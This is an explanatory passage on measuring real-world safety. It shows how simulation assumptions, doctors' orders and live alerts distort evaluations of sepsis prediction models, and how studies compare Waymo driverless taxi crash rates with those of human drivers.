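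A fair comparison in simulation can still mispredict real-world performance if the other road users behave unrealistically. Dauner and colleagues write that nuPlan's replayed vehicles are too aggressive because they ignore the car under test, while its reactive vehicles follow simple rules and are too passive. nuPlan also gives every planner perfect information about surrounding objects, so its results don't measure how well a planner handles a detector's mistakes.

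Assumptions about people can fail as well. TCAS logic assumes that pilots respond to its advice after five seconds. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS advice.

Finally, simulated scenarios must occur as often as real ones, or engineers must correct for the difference. If one near-collision occurs in a billion encounters, ordinary sampling requires billions of simulations. Engineers therefore simulate dangerous encounters more often and give each one less weight:

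weight = share of real encounters of this kind ÷ share of simulated encounters of this kind

If close crossings make up 1% of real encounters and 50% of simulated ones, each simulated close crossing has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, and every other simulated encounter has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. This method, called importance sampling, needs a good estimate of how often each kind of encounter occurs. For aircraft, engineers obtained one from nine months of radar records covering much of the continental United States.

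Driving tests often lack such weights. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) generated 2,352 deliberately dangerous scenarios for *SafeBench*, because a safety-critical situation arises only about once in 30,000 miles of real driving. They found a trade-off between performance in ordinary and in dangerous scenarios, so which driving system does better can depend on the mix of scenarios. Such tests can also be far from ordinary driving. The add-on with 5.62 collisions per kilometre had about nine per mile, while American drivers have around two police-reported crashes per million miles. The add-on's figure is useful for comparing planners on those routes, but estimating a crash rate on real roads requires records from real fleets.

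Xu and colleagues also warn that importance sampling can consistently underestimate the risk of complex systems. Weighting can't account for a kind of failure that never appeared in the simulations. The aviation industry therefore checks its simulations against real flights. The developers of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct their models. Airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months in normal operations, which showed that its alerts needed further changes.

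## Hospital records: sepsis alerts after deployment

Doctors decide how to respond to an alert, whereas simulated pilots respond as engineers assume they will. Hospital records show both the alert and what happened to the patient, so researchers can use them to link a model to real deaths. However, doctors' decisions also affect what the records show. This problem is well documented for sepsis alerts, which hundreds of US hospitals use.

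Sepsis occurs when the body's uncontrolled reaction to an infection damages its organs. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that sepsis affects about 49 million people a year and kills 11 million. Antibiotics and fluids help more when patients get them early. An early-warning model uses data from a patient's electronic record, such as pulse, blood tests and earlier illnesses, to calculate a risk score at least once an hour. When the score reaches a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor.

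No single test shows who has sepsis, so researchers apply a definition to the records. Under one common definition, Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection. The only signs of suspicion in the records are that doctors ordered a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and gave antibiotics. The outcome the model should predict therefore depends partly on the doctors' decisions.

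### How the score depends on the cut-off

The usual score is again the AUC, the area under the ROC curve (a plot of sensitivity against the rate of false alarms). Here it is the chance that a random patient with sepsis outranks a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because each patient has many risk scores, researchers often take the highest one before some cut-off time. Here is an invented example with four patients, where "onset" is the moment a patient first meets the definition of sepsis:

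| Highest risk score | Before the first test or treatment order | Before onset | Before discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 (sepsis) | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| Patient 2 (sepsis) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Patient 3 (no sepsis) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Patient 4 (no sepsis) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Pairing each patient who has sepsis with each patient who doesn't gives four pairs. In the first column, patients 1 and 2 both score higher than patient 3 but lower than patient 4, so the model ranks two of the four pairs correctly and the AUC is 0.5. The AUC rises to 1 by the last column, although the model and the patients are the same. Only the first column shows whether doctors could have learned something new from the model.

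### The Epic Sepsis Model in 2021

Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released its first sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, from December 2018 to October 2019. They measured an AUC of 0.63. With the hospital's alert threshold of 6 on a scale from 0 to 100, the stays divided as follows:

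| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Some of the correct alerts gave staff no new information, and only 183 of the 843 patients correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients with sepsis that the model missed still got timely antibiotics.

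Epic's figures were higher largely because it defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time clinicians intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

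Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined validations of the first model, covering 922,754 cases, and found an AUC of 0.65. Results varied greatly between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

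### Predicting what doctors already suspect

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and those orders enter the record. If the model uses them as inputs, as Epic's first model did with antibiotics, its risk score rises because the doctor is worried. The same orders help to classify the patient as having sepsis. The doctor's suspicion thus affects both the prediction and the outcome, which makes the model look better than it is.

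Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They used 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of these, doctors had ordered a blood culture, a lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis), antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the definition. The researchers scored the same model with three cut-offs:

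| Risk scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until onset | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before treatment began, the model ranked patients no better than chance. (An AUC is easy to misread as a share of patients. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, turns the 0.87 into a claim that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but it flagged 79% of patients with sepsis, and a higher threshold would have flagged fewer with the same AUC.)

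Reliance on doctors' orders explains only part of the drop. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while half of those with sepsis met the definition within about five hours of admission. The highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few, so an early cut-off for patients with sepsis can lower any model's AUC. Early records also contain less information. To allow for these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The additional loss of 0.06 roughly indicates how much Epic's model relied on the orders.

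Other models do better before treatment. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* describes a model that identified 97.5% of sepsis cases for which staff had already started screening and 76% of those for which they had not. The second figure better reflects what the model adds, because it covers the 2,150 patients whom staff had not yet begun to check. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports little or no drop in AUC when counting only predictions made before cultures and antibiotics. Under Sepsis-3, however, counting only predictions made before the first lactate order lowered the AUC to 0.75. Evaluators therefore have to measure how much a model depends on doctors' suspicion for each model, sepsis definition and type of order.

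### Epic's second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022 and let hospitals tune it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare sites, the study set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the included sepsis cases.

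| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision per patient | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The first version's AUC at these sites was between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, and its AUC fell only slightly when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. This is strong evidence that the model no longer depends mainly on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

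The last row matters because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour, and the researchers excluded them. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all sepsis cases. Each hospital needs its own test, since with a threshold of 37 the model would catch far fewer than 60% of the cases at Michigan.

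Precision also depends on what counts as one prediction. The model recalculates a patient's score every 15 minutes, and an alert is more useful shortly before sepsis than a week before. Wong and colleagues judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours. By that measure, staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find a correct one. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low.

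A correct alert can also come late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians, who said they would start antibiotics an average of seven hours before the onset of sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3. Correct alerts at Emory came a median of 1.9 hours before onset and 1.4 hours before the first order, so doctors there acted later than the surveyed clinicians said they would. The survey used only eight cases.

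### When a working alert looks wrong

When a sepsis alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the correct prediction can be counted as a false alarm, which lowers the alert's measured precision. Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert that nobody sees, and 20 of them develop sepsis, so precision is 20%. If the hospital turns the alerts on and early antibiotics keep 8 of those 20 from meeting the definition of sepsis, precision falls to 12%.

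Live alerts can also inflate precision by prompting doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for patients whose organs are failing for some other reason, such as heart disease. If 8 of these patients now meet the definition, precision returns to 20%, and the hospital sees no change even though 16 patients have switched categories.

Unrecognised sepsis distorts the records in a third way. If a patient dies without a culture or antibiotics, the case doesn't meet the Sepsis-3 criteria. If the model flagged that patient and staff ignored the alert, it counts as a false alarm in the records.

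Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study that live alerts may have inflated their results. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so any inflation probably favoured the new version. The researchers note that the sepsis rate stayed close to historical levels and that staff were already used to alerts from the old version. Both facts make a large distortion less likely, but a stable rate can also hide opposite changes, as in the example. The new version is probably better, but the exact size of its advantage is uncertain.

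### From predictions to deaths

Studies of deaths avoid some of these problems, because a death is much easier to identify than a case of sepsis. Two widely cited studies link sepsis models to lower mortality. One evaluated TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), from Johns Hopkins University, and the other evaluated COMPOSER, from the University of California San Diego.

| | TREWS (2022) | COMPOSER (2024) |
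|---|---|---|
| Setting | Five hospitals | Two emergency departments |
| Patients with sepsis | 6,877 whom the alert flagged before antibiotics | 6,217 |
| Comparison | Staff confirmed the alert within three hours, or did not | After the alert's introduction, or before |
| Difference in hospital deaths | 18.7% lower | 17% lower than a statistical forecast |
| Main rival explanation | Teams that respond quickly may give better care anyway | Season, staff training or the mix of patients changed |

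The TREWS researchers monitored 590,736 patients and adjusted for how ill the flagged patients were and what symptoms they had. But every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study compared faster responses with slower ones and did not test what would have happened without TREWS. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that patients who waited more than three hours may have had a small or overwhelmed care team.

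A made-up example shows how much staffing alone could explain. Suppose that 8% of patients with sepsis die on quiet shifts and 12% on busy ones, however fast staff respond to the alert. If 80% of the prompt responses and 30% of the slow ones happen on quiet shifts, the death rates are:

prompt responses: 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 12% = 8.8%

slow responses: 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 12% = 10.8%

In this example, mortality is 18.5% lower after a prompt response, almost the same difference as in the study, although responding promptly saved nobody. Adjusting for the patients' severity would not remove this difference, because the patients on both kinds of shift can be equally ill. The records would need to include workload to rule out staffing as the cause of the TREWS result, though the example doesn't show that staffing was the cause.

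Alerts can help only if staff pay attention to them, and staff paid attention to most of those from TREWS. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that they evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. But the 2026 commentary reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The hospital in *Human–machine teaming* used a version of TREWS that sent an alert only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, a change that clinicians had asked for.

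The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) cleared the commercial version of TREWS in April 2026 on different evidence. The company compared the device's flags with doctors' retrospective diagnoses in 7,732 hospital visits. The device flagged 185 of 233 sepsis cases (79.4%) within 24 hours of onset. This missed the preset target, which required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 80%. The device met the corresponding target for patients without sepsis, and 11.7% of its individual flags were correct. The FDA cleared it on its overall performance and its similarity to an earlier device. The clearance summary does not report any effect on deaths, but CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* repeats the 2022 mortality figure beside the news of the clearance, so a reader could easily mistake it for an FDA finding.

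### COMPOSER and the problem with before-and-after studies

The COMPOSER study compared 5,065 patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. The death rate fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. With groups of this size, that difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 2.7 percentage points to an increase of about 1.1.

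The published effect is larger because Boussina and colleagues compared the 9.5% with a forecast of 11.4%. Their statistical model predicted what mortality would have been without COMPOSER, using season, patient numbers, age, severity, COVID-19 infections and earlier trends. The difference of 1.9 points corresponds to 22 lives. A forecast above 10.3% is plausible, because the period after launch ran from December to April and patients with sepsis do worse in winter. But more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the gap between 10.3% and the forecast, so the result depends heavily on the forecast. The reduction was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

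During about six months of preparation, the hospital also surveyed nurses, held training sessions and revised the alert in response to their comments. Staff who think about sepsis more often may treat it faster even without an alert. Boussina and colleagues report that no other quality programme ran at the time, but their study had no comparison group from the same period, so it can't separate the effect of the model from that of the training.

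The change in treatment seems small compared with the fall in deaths. The share of patients with severe sepsis who got antibiotics on time rose 1.8 percentage points, from 82.8% to 84.6%. Even if every additional timely treatment had prevented a death, this would explain slightly less than the estimated 1.9-point fall in mortality. Patients may also have benefited from more fluids, or from antibiotics given earlier within the permitted time, but other causes are also possible.

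A before-and-after comparison can also mislead if the alert changes who is counted as having sepsis. Suppose 1,000 patients have recorded sepsis and 103 die. After the launch, doctors test and treat 100 milder cases that would previously have gone unrecorded, and 2 of those patients die. Recorded mortality falls from 10.3% to 105 ÷ 1,100 = 9.5%, although no lives were saved. In the COMPOSER study, recorded cases rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day. Winter may explain the increase, and the patients' median severity did not change, so there is no direct sign of this problem. Even so, the example shows that a modest change in who is counted could produce the study's entire raw drop in mortality.

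Some hospitals have assigned sepsis alerts at random, which addresses the staffing and season problems. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, against about 60% without it. Boussina and colleagues cite a trial with 142 patients that found fewer deaths, and a small trial of Epic's model at one hospital in which patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. These results are encouraging, but small trials at single sites are weak evidence about the many hospitals that use such alerts. Only 3 of the 11 studies in the 2025 review measured treatment or patient outcomes as well as accuracy.

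### Re-measuring a model after its use has changed the data

Records can show how often staff received an alert, whether it came before their first order, and how many patients died. Without a suitable comparison, they can't show whether a patient who recovered after an alert would have recovered without it. This comparison is easier if the hospital plans it before launching the alerts.

The cleanest measurement comes from a silent trial, in which the model calculates scores that staff don't see. The COMPOSER team ran one, and doctors reviewed the output as it arrived. A silent trial is harder to arrange once the alerts are in use, because staff come to depend on them. Wong and colleagues thought a silent comparison of both Epic versions would be ideal, but the hospitals could not turn off their alerts.

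After launch, a hospital can rely less on orders as labels by having doctors review a sample of records without seeing the model's predictions. The sample should include patients who triggered no alert, or the hospital won't find the cases that both the staff and the model missed. In the study for the FDA, software first set aside visits with no sign of infection or organ damage, and doctors reviewed the rest along with a sample of those set aside. Reviewers can recognise sepsis that nobody treated, but they can't tell which patients would have developed it without early treatment.

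To estimate that benefit, the hospital needs a comparison group of similar patients who had no alert. It could introduce the alert in some wards before others, or withhold it at random where doctors consider this ethical. It could also compare patients who scored at or just above the threshold with patients who scored just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, but the result would apply only to borderline cases.

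Deaths among all emergency patients are a useful check, because the denominator doesn't depend on who is counted as having sepsis, which an alert can change. The two San Diego departments see about 100,000 patients a year, or some 40,000 in 145 days, so saving even 22 lives would lower overall mortality by only about 0.06 percentage points. The hospital would need years of data or many partner hospitals to distinguish such a small change from statistical noise. The hospital should also count antibiotics given to patients without sepsis, a possible harm that the COMPOSER study did not measure.

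The San Diego team tracks the model's inputs, checks its sensitivity and precision every two weeks, and plans to retrain it if performance falls below a set level. A sudden change in the inputs can be a sign of a broken data feed or a new kind of patient. A fall in precision is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the model has become worse or that doctors are preventing more sepsis. If the hospital in the example with 100 alerts retrained its model on the new records, the 8 patients whom early antibiotics protected would count as never having been at risk, and the new model could stop flagging similar patients.

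## Fleet records: driverless taxis compared with human drivers

Comparing driverless taxis with human drivers is difficult, even though crashes are easier to identify than sepsis because a dented door or a broken arm can be identified without anyone having to suspect it first. Taxi companies have had to report even slight contacts, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The taxis also drive in different places and at different hours. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

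### What companies have to report

For years, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads to report their test miles and their disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the automation stops driving during a test, often because the human test driver takes over. Miles per disengagement is an unreliable measure of safety because a company can raise it by testing on quiet roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they take over, which makes the tests more dangerous. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that the state describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies. The reports also left out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation. California has since adopted rules that require companies to report more than disengagements, so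 the old and new reports don't measure the same thing.

Since 2021, a federal Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Until June 2025, almost any physical contact counted as a crash. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive.

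A crash count without mileage mostly reflects the size of the fleet. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. But Waymo's driverless mileage across all its cities also tripled, from 40 million miles in 2024 to about 121 million in 2025. The second mileage figure follows from the total of 170.7 million in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The federal reporting threshold also rose in mid-2025, so the two annual crash counts don't cover quite the same events.

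Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions behind a comparison that the evaluator makes before using such data. It starts from the claim, for example that one company's taxis injure fewer people than another's on similar streets. It then specifies:

- the outcome that represents safety, such as injuries
- the exposure, such as miles
- the streets, speeds and weather to which the claim applies
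- how events get into the records
- who controls the data and who chose the comparator

Federal crash reports alone can't support the example claim because they don't include the number of miles driven. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles, but the last item is still a problem because the organisation with the best data also has an interest in the result. The contract is a conceptual proposal, and Lin and colleagues don't use it to calculate any crash rates.

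Analysts without mileage data can still compare the kinds of crashes that companies have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses a method called quasi-induced exposure, which uses how often a vehicle is hit from behind as a proxy for how much it drives in traffic. Human drivers hit other vehicles as often as they are hit, a ratio of 1. The ratio for driverless cars was 0.12, meaning they hit another car about once for every eight times they were hit. Without the largest operator, the ratio was 0.14, but the plausible range was 0 to 0.45. If a car brakes so abruptly that others hit it more often, its ratio falls and it looks safer than it is. The method also can't measure how often the cars crash overall.

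Companies label driverless crashes differently, so a search by driver type can miss some. Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise, a General Motors-owned taxi company that stopped driverless operations in 2023, entered "remote". An analyst who selected only "none" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and one other.

### From 1,692 reports to 64 comparable crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, published an independent comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal reports and kept only the crashes comparable to those in police records of human drivers.

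| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Federal reports, July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation in use and a usable description | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would or might have reported to the police | 159 (22%) |
| Of these, crashes involving Waymo | 89 |
| Of these, crashes without a human driver in the Waymo | 64 |

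In the fourth step, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. At least two had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed the cases where this didn't happen. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups.

Counting every crash that ends with a tow would be simpler but unfair to the taxis, because companies tow a car that can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. In the federal data, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* counts 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did.

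The researchers counted 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The result depends on how the researchers sorted the reports. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample of 736 would give 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate, while counting only the 25 clear "yes" cases would give 0.5, or 88% below the human rate.

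Two checks suggest that the sorting was reasonable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a language model to apply similar criteria to the same kind of sample, and the model classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, against 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its rate would still be about 61% lower than that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues also found signs of police involvement in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. They conclude that their count is probably too high, if anything. But these percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted, so the check doesn't show that the count is too high.

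Both rates count vehicles involved in crashes, for a reason Waymo explains on its safety page. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts every crash involving one of its cars, so its fleet's rate is always a rate of crashed vehicles. Comparing that rate with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look over 70% worse than them.

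### Results by city and their limits

| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

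Austin's result is almost uninformative. With two crashes in 555,000 miles, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.4 and 13 per million. (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the difference as +4%.)

The bottom row could mislead in the same way as the example with two roads, because Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix, while the human drivers drove mostly in Phoenix and Los Angeles. The effect is small here. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city gives 3.84 per million, and Waymo's rate is 67% lower.

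Differences within cities are harder to adjust for. Both sides of the comparison exclude freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars didn't use at the time. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit, so the researchers couldn't calculate separate rates. Low speeds make injuries less likely, which favours Waymo, but dense city streets tend to have more crashes per mile, which puts it at a disadvantage.

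Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than human drivers', partly because 31 of the 64 taxis were empty. Counting crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes for both groups reduces the difference to about 75%. If crashes with empty taxis had also injured people as often as those with passengers, the difference would be about 66%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in how often a crash involves an injury, though occupied taxis may also drive different routes at different times.

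Waymo supplied the mileage data, so the study isn't fully independent. But Waymo would have to overstate its miles about threefold to account for the whole difference.

### Matching human drivers by place and time

*Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024, all at Waymo) divides the map into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres. It calculates a human crash rate for each cell from police records and traffic counts, then weights these rates by Waymo's miles in each cell, the same correction as in the example with two roads. The weighting raises the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles in San Francisco, from 4.31 to 4.91 in Phoenix, and by 21% in Los Angeles. Waymo drives more in commercial districts and less in residential areas than human drivers do, and San Francisco's busy districts are especially dangerous.

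The choice of area also greatly affects the result for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used a human rate of 2.40, which covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's rate of 1.56 is 35% lower than that, 73% lower than Chen and colleagues' rate for San Francisco County, and 81% lower than the matched rate. The last two percentages are rough because the human figures come from different years and sets of vehicles. But they suggest that IIHS's weakest result for a large sample is mostly due to comparing Waymo with people driving on easier roads.

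Chen and colleagues also compared times of day in San Francisco, using traffic estimates from 2016. A relative crash rate of 1 is the human average for the whole day.

| Time | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles | Relative human crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 to 9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 am to 3:30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 to 6:30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
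| 6:30 pm to 3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Weighting the last column by Waymo's hours raises the human rate by 7%. They had no data for matching by place and hour together.

*Do time of day and day of week matter*, a later Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, filled this gap with detailed traffic data from the company Inrix. It covered 127 million driverless miles through September 2025. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and times would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver in the same counties, depending on the severity of the crash. Compared with this matched rate, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 86% fewer with an airbag deployment and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. Without the matching, the reduction in crashes with any injury would have been roughly 69% to 75%.

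Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* reports that 53% of the injury crashes avoided in the study fell between 8 pm and 4 am, when more people drive drunk or tired. Much of the measured benefit therefore depends on how badly people drive at night.

Waymo's driving can be matched with human driving only on conditions recorded for both. Waymo suspends its service in heavy fog, rain or blowing sand, and no data show how far human drivers travel in such weather. Chen and colleagues consider these conditions rare in Waymo's cities, but the problem would grow if the company expanded to places with harsher weather. Driverless taxis are easier to study in one respect than features that drivers switch on themselves, because no driver decides when the automation is in use.

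### When the service area and the software change

Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district where human drivers crash less often than the city average. As the service spread to the dangerous northeast, the factor used to adjust the human crash rate for Waymo's mix of streets rose from below 1 to 1.38. The change in streets alone could therefore have raised Waymo's crash rate by more than a third.

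In the Phoenix area, Waymo's older Chrysler vans operated only in the suburb of Chandler, where the factor was 1.01. The Jaguars that replaced them covered a wider area, with a factor of 1.14. Comparing the two fleets' raw crash rates would mix the effect of the change in vehicle with the effect of the change in streets.

Waymo (2026) reported in June that it had added Atlanta to its analysis, begun serving airports and merged its zones in the San Francisco Bay Area. Human crash rates vary between cities, so Waymo needs a new local human benchmark for each city it enters. On surface streets, for example, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston.

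Waymo's totals combine miles driven by every version of its software. The company argues that recent miles dominate the total and that researchers have long pooled different versions of other safety systems. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect, but a poor way to detect a bad update. Of Waymo's 271 million miles through June 2026, about 51 million came from the last three months. If a new version had doubled the injury crash rate in those months, the pooled reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

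Waymo's published totals estimate 707 avoided injury crashes through March and 841 through June. The difference of 134 implies a reduction of about 80% to 85% from April through June, with no sign of a decline, although changes in Waymo's method between updates could affect this estimate.

Small changes in crash rates are harder to interpret. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 figure is based on only 16 crashes, so the drop could be due to chance.

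### The RAVE checklist

Researchers from Waymo, IIHS and other institutions published a set of rules for such studies in 2025. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The checklist asks researchers to:

- count the same kinds of crash on both sides, and allow for crashes that human drivers don't report
- match the miles to the crashes, and account for geography, road type and operating conditions
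- make cautious choices where the data require judgement
- report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash

Waymo's page quotes an example of the last rule. One system drives 1 million miles per crash, compared with 750,000 for human drivers. Another drives 500,000, compared with 250,000 for human drivers. Both systems drive 250,000 more miles per crash than human drivers, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

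The checklist improves studies, but it does not make their numbers interchangeable. Researchers at both Waymo and IIHS helped write it, yet their injury crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco differ by a factor of five. The checklist also does not define how safe a driverless taxi has to be.

### Waymo's figures beside the independent ones

Waymo's latest figures as of late November 2026, published that September, cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas. The table compares Waymo's injury results with those of the IIHS study.

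| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | Through June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Waymo crashes counted | Injury crashes that someone might have reported to the police | All crashes with a reported or alleged injury |
| Comparator | All drivers in the urban areas | Passenger vehicles in the same counties, matched by place |
| Correction for unreported human crashes | None | Assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported |
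| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human rate per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Difference | −81% | −82% |

The percentages are nearly identical, but both of the rates behind them differ greatly. Waymo's rate for its own cars is more than twice the rate IIHS gives for them, mainly because it includes minor injuries that IIHS judged nobody would have reported. Waymo's rate for human drivers is also higher, because it adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to dangerous streets. In San Francisco, the human rate is 6.71 in Waymo's analysis and 1.27 in that of IIHS. Waymo's use of a smaller area raises the rate by a factor of roughly 2.4, the correction for unreported crashes by 1.5 and the extra weight on dangerous streets by 1.4. Together, these explain almost all of the gap.

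The correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that cities may differ. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to crashes with airbag deployments, and it also reports 82% fewer of those. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

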